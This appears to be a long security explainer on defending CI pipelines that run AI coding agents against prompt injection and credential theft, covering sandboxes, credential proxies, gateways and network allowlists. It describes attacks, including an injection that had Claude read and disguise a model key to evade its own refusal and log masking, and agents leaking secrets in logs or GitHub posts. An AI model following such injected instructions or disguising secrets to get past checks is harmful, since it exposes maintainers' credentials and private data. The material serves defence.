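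A model may also guard some kinds of secret less carefully than others. Wiz examined the actions when their default models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old. The models were very cautious with secrets that a workflow passes in the usual way, but less reliable with credentials that an earlier step, such as a login to a cloud provider, had saved as a file on the runner. In one test, Gemini refused to post the credentials in an issue but printed them in the workflow's log. Claude had to read such a file to recognise that the secrets in it were sensitive, so with detailed logging switched on, they were already in the log by the time Claude declined to repeat them.

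Some harnesses try to clean the text before the agent reads it. Anthropic's removes comments and characters that a browser would not display, which helps against instructions hidden from human readers, like those Microsoft found in one issue. It keeps visible sentences because the agent needs them to do its job, so an injection written in visible sentences still reaches the agent.

Many workflow authors also warn the agent in the prompt to ignore injected instructions. Wang and colleagues don't count these warnings as a defense in their analysis, because the same model interprets both the warning and the attack. They instead recommend putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted tool, but RyotaK's injection worked on a workflow that already did this.

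Wiz advises maintainers to assume that an attacker who controls the agent's input will succeed. This assumption overstates the success rate of any one attempt, but it is sensible when deciding what else to put in the job.

### Instruction files from an unmerged pull request

Injection is harder to resist when the attacker's text arrives in an agent instruction file. A harness typically reads this file from its starting folder and adds the contents to the prompt before the model begins work. If a pipeline has fetched an unmerged pull request into that folder, the contributor may have written or changed the file.

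A demand to run a command looks out of place in an issue that a triage agent is meant to describe or label. That mismatch is one of the best signs of an injection, but it is missing when the injection is in an instruction file, which is supposed to contain demands for the model to follow. The model can then refuse only if it recognises a particular demand as harmful. A false rule about which warnings a reviewer may ignore could look just like a real one, and the model often has no independent way to check what the maintainers want.

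Claude refused both hackerbot-claw instruction files, which shows that models can resist this route. But two refusals in one repository are weak evidence that they would resist a patient attacker who asks for something less conspicuous.

A flaw in the code editor Cursor let an attacker run hidden code through a request that itself gave the model no reason to refuse (The Hacker News, 2026). In the case Novee Security highlighted, the instruction file in a downloaded repository led Cursor's agent to perform a routine Git operation, and the attacker had prepared the repository so that this operation ran the code. Assaf Levkovich, a security researcher, says the code ran "outside the agent's reasoning chain". Cursor described the flaw as a sandbox escape, and versions from 2.5 onwards are not affected. The example concerns a developer's machine, but an agent in a pipeline also performs Git operations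 on files that strangers have written.

A project can avoid most of this by starting the harness in a folder that contains only the default branch and giving the agent the pull request as material to read. A changed instruction file then reaches the model as part of the pull request rather than as trusted instructions from the harness, though the model may still follow malicious text in it.

### Commands that ran before Gemini CLI's sandbox

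A harness also loads settings and acts on them without calling the model. In Google's Gemini CLI, a settings file from a pull request could make the harness run an attacker's command before its sandbox started. Google disclosed the problem on April 24, 2026, in a security advisory that OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces. The flaw received the number CVE-2026-12537 two months later.

In interactive use, Gemini CLI loads a folder's configuration only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. No user is present in a pipeline to do this, so versions before 0.39.1 automatically trusted the folder when running unattended and loaded its settings and environment variables. This was reasonable when the folder held the maintainers' own files, but not when it held a stranger's pull request.

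MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of the flaw, places the error in the code that launches the sandbox's container. It used text from the configuration in an operating-system command without properly neutralising it, so the attacker's code ran on the runner, outside the container that should have confined the agent.

The attack on Gemini CLI went straight from the trigger to running code. Kovacs points out in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that it involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped it. Novee Security, whose researcher Elad Meged reported the flaw, said that in every affected workflow an outsider gained access to "whatever secrets, credentials, and source code the workflow could reach".

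The advisory gives the problem the maximum CVSS score of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10 under version 4 and 7.8 under version 3. For a particular project, the job's secrets and permissions matter more than the score. A job with no secrets and no write token would have given the attacker little more than a temporary machine. MITRE's record includes a June 24 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation.

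The same advisory covers a second flaw, which did require an injection. Many workflows run Gemini CLI in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, but that mode ignored detailed limits on which shell commands the agent could use. A maintainer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers started from a public issue and combined this flaw with an exposed credentials file to gain the power to edit resources across a Google Cloud project. Correct command limits might have stopped Pillar's attack at the tool-use stage, but they could not have stopped Novee's, which ran before the agent had called any tool.

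Google's fix makes unattended runs follow the same rule as interactive ones, so Gemini CLI no longer loads a folder's configuration unless the workflow explicitly trusts the folder. According to Penligent, a security company summarising Google's documentation, the program ignores an untrusted folder's settings, environment files and custom commands, and doesn't connect to the external tool servers the folder specifies. Google's action normally runs the latest version of Gemini CLI, so most workflows would have received the fix automatically. Workflows that had pinned an older version needed to upgrade.

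The fix leaves the workflow's author to decide whether to trust the folder. Google says the author can declare it trusted if the workflow handles only trusted input, but should follow Google's hardening guidance before doing so if the workflow handles input from strangers. Workflows that relied on the old behaviour stop loading their project settings until someone updates them, so a hurried maintainer has a reason to switch trust back on and skip the hardening. The program can't detect whether the hardening was done.

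Anthropic responded differently to some later findings, flaws in Claude Code that Novee presented at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026. 송 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that a pull request or an issue was enough to expose a pipeline's secrets, and that Anthropic replied that the software was working as designed. If a vendor regards such behaviour as intended, maintainers can't expect an update to remove it and have to build the boundary themselves.

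A sandbox that the harness launches can't contain the harness's own start-up, but the workflow can set a boundary before the harness reads any files. It can run the whole harness inside a container, provided that the secrets stay outside, or use GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which withholds secrets from runs that a fork starts. In either case the attacker's code still runs, but it can steal much less.

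Other harnesses besides Gemini CLI also act before their models do. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes Manifold Security's research on the Git commands that many agents run at launch to identify the project and any changed files. An attacker who controls the repository's Git configuration can use those commands to run code. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counted eight such flaws, four of them still unpatched, across seven coding agents. Pipelines are probably less exposed than developers who open a repository sent to them as an archive, because Git does not copy a repository's own configuration when it fetches a pull request.

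## What does a sandbox on the runner keep the agent from doing?

When a hijacked agent calls its tools, the attacker is in effect choosing the commands, so useful limits can't depend on whether a command looks reasonable. With a sandbox, the operating system enforces limits on the running program. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, these limits hold whatever the model chose to run, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

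A sandbox combines several mechanisms that act at different stages of the attack, and coding agent vendors don't all use the same ones.

### The parts of a process sandbox

On Linux, a namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the file system or the list of running programs. Bubblewrap, an open-source tool that both Claude Code and Codex use, starts a command inside new namespaces. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a setup in which the command can access only the folders that the configuration lists. If the command tries to open a credentials file anywhere else, the system reports that no such file exists, which blocks the attack at the credential-access stage.

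By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole machine, including files that hold credentials, and it has no built-in list of credentials to hide. These defaults strictly limit writing but do little to protect a key saved on disk, such as one left by an earlier cloud login.

A separate view of processes also protects credentials. Without it, a command may be able to inspect other programs running under the same user account, including the harness, which usually holds the model provider's key.

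Read-only mounts let a program read a folder without changing it. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even inside the working folder, the sandbox blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and extensions. Otherwise a command could edit them to give itself more permissions, or to make Claude Code run code outside the sandbox later. These limits apply at the tool-use stage and also make it harder for an attack to spread.

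Even in a sandbox, an agent that repairs code has to be able to change the project's files, so a hijacked agent can leave malicious code in a build script. A later step in the same job may then run that code without a sandbox. OpenAI advises maintainers to run Codex as the last step in a job so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes.

A system-call filter restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Claude Code has an optional filter that stops commands from opening Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. This limits tool use by preventing a confined program from acting through an unconfined one. Some services reachable through these sockets have far more power than the agent. Anthropic warns that access to the socket for Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively gives access to the whole host.

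Removing secrets from the environment is a more direct way to keep credentials from the agent. Workflows often put secrets in environment variables, which a program normally inherits from its parent, but the harness can delete some of these variables before it starts a command. According to a copy of Gemini CLI's documentation hosted by Mintlify, the program hides variables whose names contain words such as "token", "secret" or "key". A rule like this misses secrets stored in variables whose names don't contain any of the listed words.

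Administrator rights can undo much of this protection, because an administrator can usually read other programs' memory. The default user on a GitHub-hosted runner typically has these rights, so OpenAI's action removes them before it starts Codex, and nothing in the job can restore them. On Linux, the action also blocks access to powerful local services, including Docker's, and sets a kernel flag that stops Codex and any program it starts from gaining new privileges on the host. These measures mainly protect secrets held in another program's memory.

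Blocking network access can stop an attack at the outward-action stage. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside. Traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination's name against an egress allowlist. Programs that can't use the proxy, such as most database clients, can't connect even to destinations on the list.

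Anthropic says a sandbox must limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out any key it can read if the network is open, and it could alter system files to regain network access if it can write anywhere.

### What the vendors switch on by default

The GitHub actions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have quite different defaults.

| Action | Default limits on the agent | Automatic change when strangers can start it |
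|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission rules for tools; no process sandbox | Removes some secrets from the environment of child processes; separates their view of processes if Bubblewrap is available |
| OpenAI | No administrator rights; a sandbox that limits writing; a proxy that holds the model key | None; the same limits apply |
| Google | No process sandbox; the action approves tool calls automatically | None; Google advises maintainers to restrict tools and permissions |

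Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's action adds some protection automatically, but only when a workflow's author allows users without write access. *Security*, the action's security page, calls the removal of secrets "best-effort" and says that it reduces but does not eliminate the risk of prompt injection. A workflow's author can also limit how many times Claude may call a particular script in one run, which is useful for a triage agent that should change an issue's labels only once or twice.

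Anthropic's default makes some sense, because a workflow that only maintainers can start is less exposed. But a maintainer may ask Claude to review a stranger's pull request that contains hostile text, and Claude then reads that text with the extra protection off.

OpenAI's action has the strongest defaults of the three. Its repository documentation, *Codex GitHub Action*, says that Codex runs without administrator rights and in a sandbox that lets it write to the project's folder. For the same purpose, OpenAI now recommends a newer permission profile that gives Codex no network access, so the workflow has to install any libraries before Codex starts.

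In OpenAI's read-only mode, Codex can't change files or use the network directly, but it keeps its elevated privileges. *Codex GitHub Action*, a guide on OpenAI's developer site, therefore warns against relying on this mode alone to protect secrets. The model key passes through a proxy on the same machine, and Codex could read the key if it reached the proxy's memory. Dropping administrator rights therefore protects the key better than forbidding changes to files.

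Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists several kinds of sandbox, but the user has to enable one. Google's action has no dedicated sandbox setting in version 0.1.21, whose definition Ecosyste.ms' *google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli* (2025) reproduces. The action puts the model key in the agent's environment and runs the agent in the mode that approves tool calls automatically. A workflow's author can still enable a sandbox through Gemini CLI's general settings.

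In April 2026, Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security*, a change to the action's repository, explicitly turned the sandbox off in the example configurations and replaced most of the shell commands with built-in tools for reading and searching files. The example for scheduled triage gives the agent no GitHub token because the issues it reads are untrusted. The accompanying *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*, also from Google, recommends few tools, narrow permissions and runs that a maintainer starts deliberately.

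An attacker can do much less with an agent that can only read and search files than with one that has a shell. A shell sandbox would add little protection, because there are no shell commands to confine. The agent's safety depends on which files its reading tool can open, and Claude Code had a gap in its limits on this.

Some sandboxes also depend on the runner's operating system and settings. Bubblewrap needs a kernel feature that recent versions of Ubuntu restrict by default. OpenAI's action enables the feature on GitHub's Linux runners, but projects that host their own runners have to enable it themselves. OpenAI doesn't support a sandbox on GitHub's Windows runners, so the action won't start there unless the workflow's author selects the "unsafe" option.

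Claude Code, by contrast, runs commands without a sandbox by default if its sandbox is on but can't start. A maintainer can make it stop instead, which is safer in an unattended pipeline because nobody is watching for a warning.

### The file reader outside Claude Code's sandbox

In June 2026, Microsoft published the clearest documented case of a sandbox that worked but covered too little. Its researchers set up a test workflow that ran Claude Code Action and allowed users without write access. That setting turned on Anthropic's extra protection, so shell commands ran under Bubblewrap with the secrets removed from their environment.

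The researchers first obtained a shell on the runner and had a frontier AI model use it to look for weaknesses. After an hour of automated work, the model had found nothing useful. They then gave it the source code of the action and the obfuscated code of the underlying Anthropic SDK, directed its analysis and tested what it suggested. This led them to discover that the harness ran Claude's shell commands in separate, confined processes but read files in its own process.

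The harness's own environment still contained the model provider's key, so an injection could have Claude read that environment with the file-reading tool instead of the shell. In Microsoft's test, Claude did so and the tool returned the key.

Two more defences could have stopped the key from leaking. Claude tends to refuse to reveal something it recognises as a credential, and GitHub automatically hides known types of credential in logs and comments. The researchers' injection got past both by presenting the task as routine and having Claude alter the key's appearance. An attacker could then have collected the key through a web request, an issue comment or the job's log, depending on the target workflow's tools and settings.

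The test is good evidence that the route from injection to credential access worked with Anthropic's protection switched on. The researchers ran it in a lab, on a workflow they had configured themselves, so it doesn't show how many real projects were exposed or whether anyone attacked them.

The gap followed from a design that Anthropic had already described. When Anthropic introduced the automatic removal of secrets in March 2026, it wrote in the release note that the parent process would keep the credentials for its own calls to the model. Its example was an issue that tricks Claude into running a shell command. The protection covered that case but not a tool that runs inside the parent process.

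Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The file-reading tool can no longer open some sensitive system files that expose information about running processes.

This closes the route Microsoft used, but the file reader still runs outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, so do Claude Code's tools for editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web, and any additional tool servers on the machine. Permission rules govern the built-in tools instead. If a maintainer uses the sandbox's settings to hide a folder from shell commands, the file reader can still open it, and the sandbox's list of permitted network addresses doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. Maintainers therefore have to set each restriction in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules, or put the entire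 harness inside a larger boundary.

### The same hijacked agent in three set-ups

Suppose a triage agent reads new issues and returns a list of labels, which a second job applies. The agent has a shell and tools for reading files, editing files, and fetching web pages. The harness holds the model key, and an earlier step has saved a cloud credential in a file outside the project's folder. An attacker has hijacked the agent through an issue.

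The sandbox in this example is stricter than Claude Code's default. Programs inside it can read only the project's folder and ordinary system software, can write only to that folder and a temporary one, and have no network access. The harness runs outside the sandbox and passes tool calls into it.

| | No sandbox | Only the shell sandboxed | All tools sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The project's files, the cloud credential and the model key | Through the shell, only the project's files; through the file reader, also the cloud credential, and the model key unless the harness blocks it | The project's files |
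| What it can change | Any file on the machine, if it has administrator rights | Through the shell, project and temporary files; through the file editor, any other file that the runner's user can write and no rule protects | Project and temporary files |
| What it can contact | Any internet address | Through the shell, nothing; through the web tool, any address that the permission rules allow | Nothing directly; the harness contacts the model provider |

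If only the shell is sandboxed, the attacker can still steal the credential without running a command. The agent can read the credential with its file reader and send it out in a request with its web tool. Permission rules could block either tool, but the maintainer would have to foresee the need for them.

With all the tools sandboxed, the attacker can't read either credential or send anything out directly. They can still make the agent return the wrong labels, which the second job may apply, or plant malicious code in the project's folder. That code does harm only if a later step runs it or it leaves the runner.

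A project can also run the entire harness and its tools in a container, which Anthropic suggests for covering everything its shell sandbox misses. This confines every tool, but it also puts the model key inside the container, because the harness needs it. The cloud credential outside the container is safe, but the file reader may again be able to reach the model key. Keeping that key out as well requires a credential proxy or something similar.

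### Filters that inspect the command's text

Many harnesses also check each command before running it. They compare its text with patterns that the maintainer or vendor has allowed or forbidden, and some use a second model to assess whether the command looks safe. These filters are easy to add and need no support from the operating system, but they have failed repeatedly.

Shell commands are hard to filter reliably, mainly because the shell language is so flexible that the same action can be written in many different ways. A list of forbidden patterns covers only the variants its author anticipated. A short list of permitted commands is stricter, but many ordinary programs can start other programs or write files when given the right options. The filter must also interpret each command exactly as the shell will, since any difference can let a harmful command through.

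Much of what determines a command's effect is also missing from its text. A permitted command may run a script from the project's folder, and the attacker may already have had the agent rewrite that script. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's own patterns match only the text of the call, so they don't detect a program that a script starts. A sandbox acts when the running program tries to open a file or make a connection, so it doesn't need to interpret the command.

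RyotaK's roughly 50 reports of ways around Claude Code's permission system show how hard it is to close every gap. Until Google fixed it, the filter in Gemini CLI's automatic-approval mode did not work at all.

Google's April changes to its example workflows moved away from filtering shell text. Earlier versions allowed a few shell commands for printing, searching and reading. The prompt for scheduled triage also told the model to avoid certain shell constructs for security reasons, which relied on a possibly hijacked model to restrict its own commands. The new version drops that instruction and replaces the shell with a file-reading tool, which is more reliable than trying to recognise every dangerous use of the shell.

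Filters can also weaken a sandbox. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. A rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a command can leave the sandbox because its text matches a pattern. Maintainers can also list commands that always run outside, which Anthropic says is risky for any program that acts on files Claude can write. For a pipeline that reads strangers' text, it makes sense to forbid retries outside the sandbox and keep the list of exceptions empty.

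Permission rules are still useful for tools the sandbox doesn't cover and for actions over connections it has to allow, such as changes to the repository on GitHub. Sandboxes have flaws too, as the escape from Cursor's sandbox and a later one from Codex's showed, but an attacker has to find an error in the boundary, not just another way to phrase a command.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

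A process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine differ mainly in how much the agent's programs share with the rest of the system. A process sandbox is the lightest of the three, starting almost instantly, and it can give each command its own limits. But the confined program uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape.

A container usually shares the kernel too. Its advantage is that it can easily hold the harness and all its tools. In Gemini CLI's container sandbox, the agent can change the project's folder but is cut off from most other files on the machine. This avoids the kind of gap Microsoft found between a confined shell and an unconfined file reader. The container doesn't protect anything the workflow passes into it, such as a model key.

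Google describes gVisor as the strongest isolation available for Gemini CLI. gVisor runs a container on a substitute kernel, an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls, so the agent's programs have much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Gemini CLI uses gVisor only if the user has installed it and selects it by name.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the physical computer. To escape, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which is harder to attack than a kernel that many programs share. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts and tool calls when Claude works with untrusted content.

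Running a sandbox inside a container doesn't always provide the full protection of both. Bubblewrap can't create a fresh view of processes inside an ordinary unprivileged container, so Claude Code offers a weaker mode that exposes information about other processes to sandboxed commands. Anthropic advises using this mode only if the outer container already provides the isolation the project needs.

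Gemini CLI has a more serious version of this problem. Google tells users who already run it in a container, and want it to start a second one as a sandbox, to give the outer container access to the host's Docker service. Anthropic says that access effectively opens the host. The inner sandbox may still confine the agent's commands, but the outer container no longer offers much protection if an attacker takes over the harness.

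GitHub's hosted runners are already virtual machines, which put a strong boundary between the agent and GitHub's systems or other projects' jobs. The job's own secrets are still exposed because they are inside the same machine as the agent. OpenAI warns that on reused self-hosted runners, its action's changes to user accounts and local services can outlast the job, and it recommends disposable machines.

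The position of a boundary matters more than its strength for preventing credential theft. A process sandbox can stop the agent from stealing a key if it separates the two, but a virtual machine containing both can't. A project can put its publishing tokens and cloud credentials behind the stronger boundary by using them only in a separate job, which runs on a different machine. The model key is harder to move because, while the agent runs, the harness needs either the key or something that can use it on the harness's behalf.

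## What changes when credentials are kept out of the agent's environment?

A hijacked agent can't copy a key that was never in its container, whatever tools it has. But the harness still has to authenticate every call to the model, so it needs a credential proxy. In a simple example from ZenML's *Credential proxy*, an agent has to look up a fact in a private wiki that requires a valid token. The agent sends its request without the token, and a proxy in a separate container adds it and forwards the request. The agent receives the answer but can't read the token.

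Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment blocks theft at the credential-access stage. The agent can still make requests, and if it is hijacked, it will make the ones the attacker wants.

### Hiding a key or withholding it

Most measures available on a single runner hide a key from programs running close to it. Apache Magpie's setup, for instance, starts Claude Code with a cleaned environment and sandboxes its shell commands. Its developers acknowledge that this doesn't stop a targeted attacker who knows the project's folder contains a secret, because Claude's file-reading tool can read the secret. Hiding a key works only if it covers every route to the key. Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action succeeded because Anthropic had left a route open through one tool.

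If the maintainer never gives a key to the container or machine where the agent runs, they don't have to predict which tool might find it. To steal the key, an attacker needs a flaw in the isolation boundary or a mistake that put the key inside it.

GitHub's *Authentication Architecture* describes a firewall tool that GitHub built for agents. The tool gives model keys only to a proxy's container, but it puts a GitHub token in the agent's own container. A small library removes the token from the environment once a program has read it, and the container's start-up process deletes its own copy about a second later. A program that searches the environment after that won't find the token, but a copy remains in the memory of the program that read it first.

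Where a withheld key is kept also matters. A serious kernel flaw could expose a key in a neighbouring container, but not a key given only to a later job.

### The three layers of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub released Agentic Workflows as a preview in February 2026. A maintainer writes a file that describes a task in plain language and includes settings such as permissions and allowed websites. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow, which can run Claude Code, Codex or several other agents.

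GitHub's *Under the hood*, published that March, starts from the fact that the steps of an ordinary Actions job aren't isolated from one another. GitHub's engineers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse its legitimate connections. Their design has three layers.

The lowest layer, the substrate, consists of the runner's virtual machine, its kernel and container software, and three trusted containers: a firewall, an API proxy for calls to the model, and a gateway for calls to other tools. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the substrate keeps the agent's container from reading the memory of the other containers even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container. An exploitable flaw in the kernel, the container software or one of the trusted containers could break this isolation, and the layers above might then fail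 too. GitHub is previewing small virtual machines as a stronger alternative to containers on compatible hosts.

The configuration layer determines which containers start, what they can connect to and which credentials each one receives. Separate containers don't protect a key if the configuration puts it in the agent's container. By default, the agent's job has read-only access to GitHub and receives no repository secrets, but GitHub warns that a workflow's author can pass credentials to the agent, its tools or extra steps. The author can also do this by accident, because a secret declared for the whole workflow instead of just the step that needs it can reach the agent, according to GitHub's *Authentication*. The compiler rejects some dangerous settings, and its strict mode refuses write permissions for the agent's job, but GitHub still lists overly permissive settings as a way this layer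 can fail.

The planning layer divides a run into stages and defines what data can pass between them. The agent can only propose changes. A later job holds the write token and starts after the agent has finished, so a hijacked agent can't steal the token.

GitHub couldn't keep everything out of the agent's container because coding agents need compilers, interpreters and libraries, and installing them again would duplicate set-up work and require more network access. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the runner's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. If an earlier step has saved a cloud credential on the runner, the agent may be able to read it unless the credential is in a covered folder. Maintainers can avoid this risk by keeping cloud logins out of the agent's job.

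### A model call through the proxy

Suppose a triage agent based on Claude has read a new issue and needs the model's next reply. *Authentication Architecture* describes the route its request takes:

1. The harness sends the request, without a usable key, to the proxy's internal address, which its settings contain in place of Anthropic's.
2. The proxy removes any authentication details that came with the request and adds the key from its own environment.
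3. The proxy sends the request out through the firewall, which permits only listed domains.
4. Anthropic's reply comes back through the firewall and the proxy to the harness.

The agent's software needs no changes, because the major providers already let users set a different address. Removing the agent's own authentication details in the second step also stops a hijacked agent from calling the provider through an attacker-controlled account.

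*Authentication Architecture* gives three illustrations, rather than test results, in which a compromised agent tries to steal the key or send it out and fails. Still, the main protection follows from the key's location, so it doesn't depend on the model refusing anything or on recognising the key in the agent's output. GitHub's system searches a run's files for exact secret values before saving them, but that search would miss a key whose appearance the agent had changed, as Claude did in Microsoft's test.

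The proxy can also replace the stored model key with a short-lived one obtained through OIDC. The attack that RyotaK demonstrated relied on stealing the credentials a job uses to request an identity token. GitHub's proxy keeps those credentials out of the agent's container, exchanges the identity token for an access token, and renews the access token before it expires. Workflows that use Claude have had this option since June 2026. With it, the repository contains no long-lived Anthropic key, and the agent never receives the temporary one.

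Projects can also use the firewall tool without Agentic Workflows, but they then have to make sure the proxy is on, because it is optional there.

### A tool call through the gateway

Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. An MCP server provides these tools and usually needs a credential for the service behind them. In Agentic Workflows, a gateway sits between the agent and these servers.

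When the triage agent requests an older issue, the harness sends the request through the firewall to the gateway, with a key that works only at the gateway. The gateway passes the request to GitHub's MCP server, which runs in its own container and has the real GitHub token. The server fetches the issue and returns it through the gateway. For a tool that runs elsewhere on the internet, the gateway itself can add the tool's real token to the request. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, still a draft, forbids the gateway from sharing one server's credentials with another, so a compromised wiki server shouldn't expose the GitHub token.

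The gateway handles individual tool calls, so it can apply more precise rules than a network filter. For example, a workflow can let the agent read issues and search code but not delete a repository. The gateway can also stop injections from reaching the agent by removing text written by people the project doesn't trust. In public repositories, it does so by default for everyone except owners, members, collaborators and a few other trusted accounts. But a triage agent has to read strangers' issues, and GitHub tells users to turn the filter off for such workflows.

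The gateway is a valuable target because it has the tool credentials and starts the servers' containers through the runner's Docker service, which effectively gives it access to the whole host. An attacker who took over the gateway could undo much of the separation.

### Simpler measures for ordinary workflows

Many projects run an agent in an ordinary workflow with no proxy or gateway. A few settings can still limit the damage from stolen credentials, though most of them don't prevent the theft.

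| Measure | Does it prevent theft? | What a successful thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout leaves no token on disk | Yes, for that copy | Nothing from the disk; the job may hold the token elsewhere |
| Permissions set for each job | No | Only the powers that job needed |
| One narrow key for each workflow | No | Access to one workflow's service or account |
| Short-lived tokens | No | Access until the token expires |

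The checkout action uses the job's repository token to fetch the project's files and, by default, leaves it on the runner so that later steps can push changes. actsense's *Unsafe Checkout* warns that any later step in the job can read the token. According to GitHub's notes in *Checkout v7*, the action has saved the token in a separate temporary file since version 6. People are therefore less likely to publish it by accident with the project's folder, but an agent on the same runner may still be able to read the file. Turning off `persist-credentials` keeps the token from staying on disk. A workflow that pushes its own commits can't easily do without the saved token, which is a good reason to push from another job.

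Permissions work best when the author sets them for each job, because a single list for the whole workflow gives the agent every permission that any job needs. A stolen read-only token gives an attacker almost nothing useful if the repository is public, but it exposes the source code if the repository is private. Agentic Workflows can divide permissions further by issuing a separate token for each type of write, so that the token for posting comments can't start another workflow.

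Using a separate key for each workflow also lets maintainers revoke a stolen one without stopping everything else. Cline's nightly publishing tokens were not separated this way and could also publish production releases. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) described Actions secrets as belonging to a repository or an organisation, and announced plans to let maintainers tie a secret to a specific workflow, branch or environment. An altered or unexpected workflow would then not receive the secret, but a hijacked agent inside the intended workflow still could, because that workflow would meet all the conditions for its release.

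Short-lived tokens help less when the attacker acts quickly. Cline's npm token was still usable eight days after the company had removed the vulnerable workflow, and a token that expired with its job would have been useless by then. In hackerbot-claw's second attack on Datadog, however, the attacker's code pushed a new branch within about two minutes, while the job's token was still valid. Agentic Workflows can use GitHub App tokens that GitHub creates for a single run and revokes at the end, even if the run fails. This leaves an attacker very little time to use a stolen token after the run, but doesn't prevent misuse during it.

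### The confused deputy problem

A credential proxy can easily become a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The proxy adds the key to requests from the agent's container, and it cannot distinguish requests that serve the maintainer from requests that serve an attacker.

GitHub warns that its API proxy "should not be treated as a separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running in the agent's container. Any program there, including one an attacker has planted, may be able to make model calls through the proxy. The attacker could then use the project's model account for as long as the job runs.

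Usage limits keep this loss small. By default, GitHub stops a run after 1,000 credits ($10) and skips further runs of a workflow that has used 5,000 credits ($50) within 24 hours. These caps wouldn't apply to someone who stole the key and used it on another machine.

Misusing a tool's credential can do more harm. Suppose a company has a public repository and several private ones, and lets its public triage agent use a token that can read them all, so that the agent can find related bugs. A stranger's issue misleads the agent into looking up an unreleased product in a private repository and describing it in a reply. The agent sends an ordinary read request to the gateway. GitHub's MCP server adds the token, and GitHub returns the text because the token permits it. A later job posts the reply in public, so the attacker obtains private data without copying a credential or escaping the sandbox.

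Limiting the token's scope is the most reliable defence here. If the token can read only the public repository, GitHub refuses requests to read a private one, whatever the agent or gateway does. The gateway can also restrict the agent to named repositories, but by default it allows every repository the token can reach. The gateway's filter for untrusted authors wouldn't protect the private text, because it treats everything in a private repository as trusted. The filter could help only by keeping the stranger's issue from the agent, but the agent has to read such issues to triage them.

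GitHub anticipated this kind of leak. Its *Security Best Practices* describes an automatic "lockdown" for workflows in public repositories that use a custom token, in which the agent's GitHub tools return only items by people who can push to the repository. *MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a more direct control, in which the gateway labels data by the private repository it came from, and a server that writes output accepts only data whose labels are on its list. But if the agent has been given access to all repositories, the corresponding list accepts every label, so this control wouldn't have stopped the leak in the example.

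A gateway that limits operations can block whole types of request. The blogger mutasem101's *Don't give your AI agent API keys* gives the example of an agent that manages documentation and should never be able to delete a repository. The gateway can reject a deletion request even if the token would allow it. It can't block the triage agent's request this way, because reading issues and files is that agent's job.

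Capping the number of tool calls could keep an attacker from copying an entire issue tracker in one run, though a single call may still expose a password or an unreleased product. mutasem101 also suggests that the gateway hold important requests until a person approves them. This is practical for rare actions such as sending an email, but not for every read by an agent meant to work unattended.

The proxy and the gateway also record the requests they handle, so maintainers can later find out what a hijacked agent did with the project's authority. If an attacker instead stole a key and used it from another machine, maintainers would have only whatever the service provider logged.

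## Can network restrictions stop stolen credentials from leaving?

An egress allowlist can stop a hijacked agent from sending a stolen key to the attacker's server. But it doesn't stop the agent from posting the key on GitHub, because an agent that works on GitHub must be able to connect to it. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published tests in which agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leaked credentials this way.

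### How an egress allowlist works

A maintainer usually writes an allowlist as site names, such as a package index's, but computers connect to numerical addresses. A program normally looks up a site's address in the domain name system (DNS) before connecting. A DNS filter can refuse lookups of unlisted names, but it doesn't stop a program that already has the address.

The kernel handles every connection, so network rules enforced there are harder to bypass. However, these rules match IP addresses, which change often and may be shared by unrelated sites. A proxy can check the site's name on each connection, but only if the agent's traffic has to pass through it.

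Most products combine these methods. Depot, which provides GitHub Actions runners, filters a whole runner with kernel rules and the machine's hosts file. It warns that any process with administrator rights can change the rules. A filter on the same machine as the agent is therefore reliable only if the project confines the agent or removes its administrator rights.

A filter outside the machine avoids this problem. GitHub announced enforceable network limits for its hosted runners in its March 2026 roadmap. The planned firewall would sit outside the runner's virtual machine, where even an administrator inside the machine could not alter it.

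### GitHub's Agent Workflow Firewall

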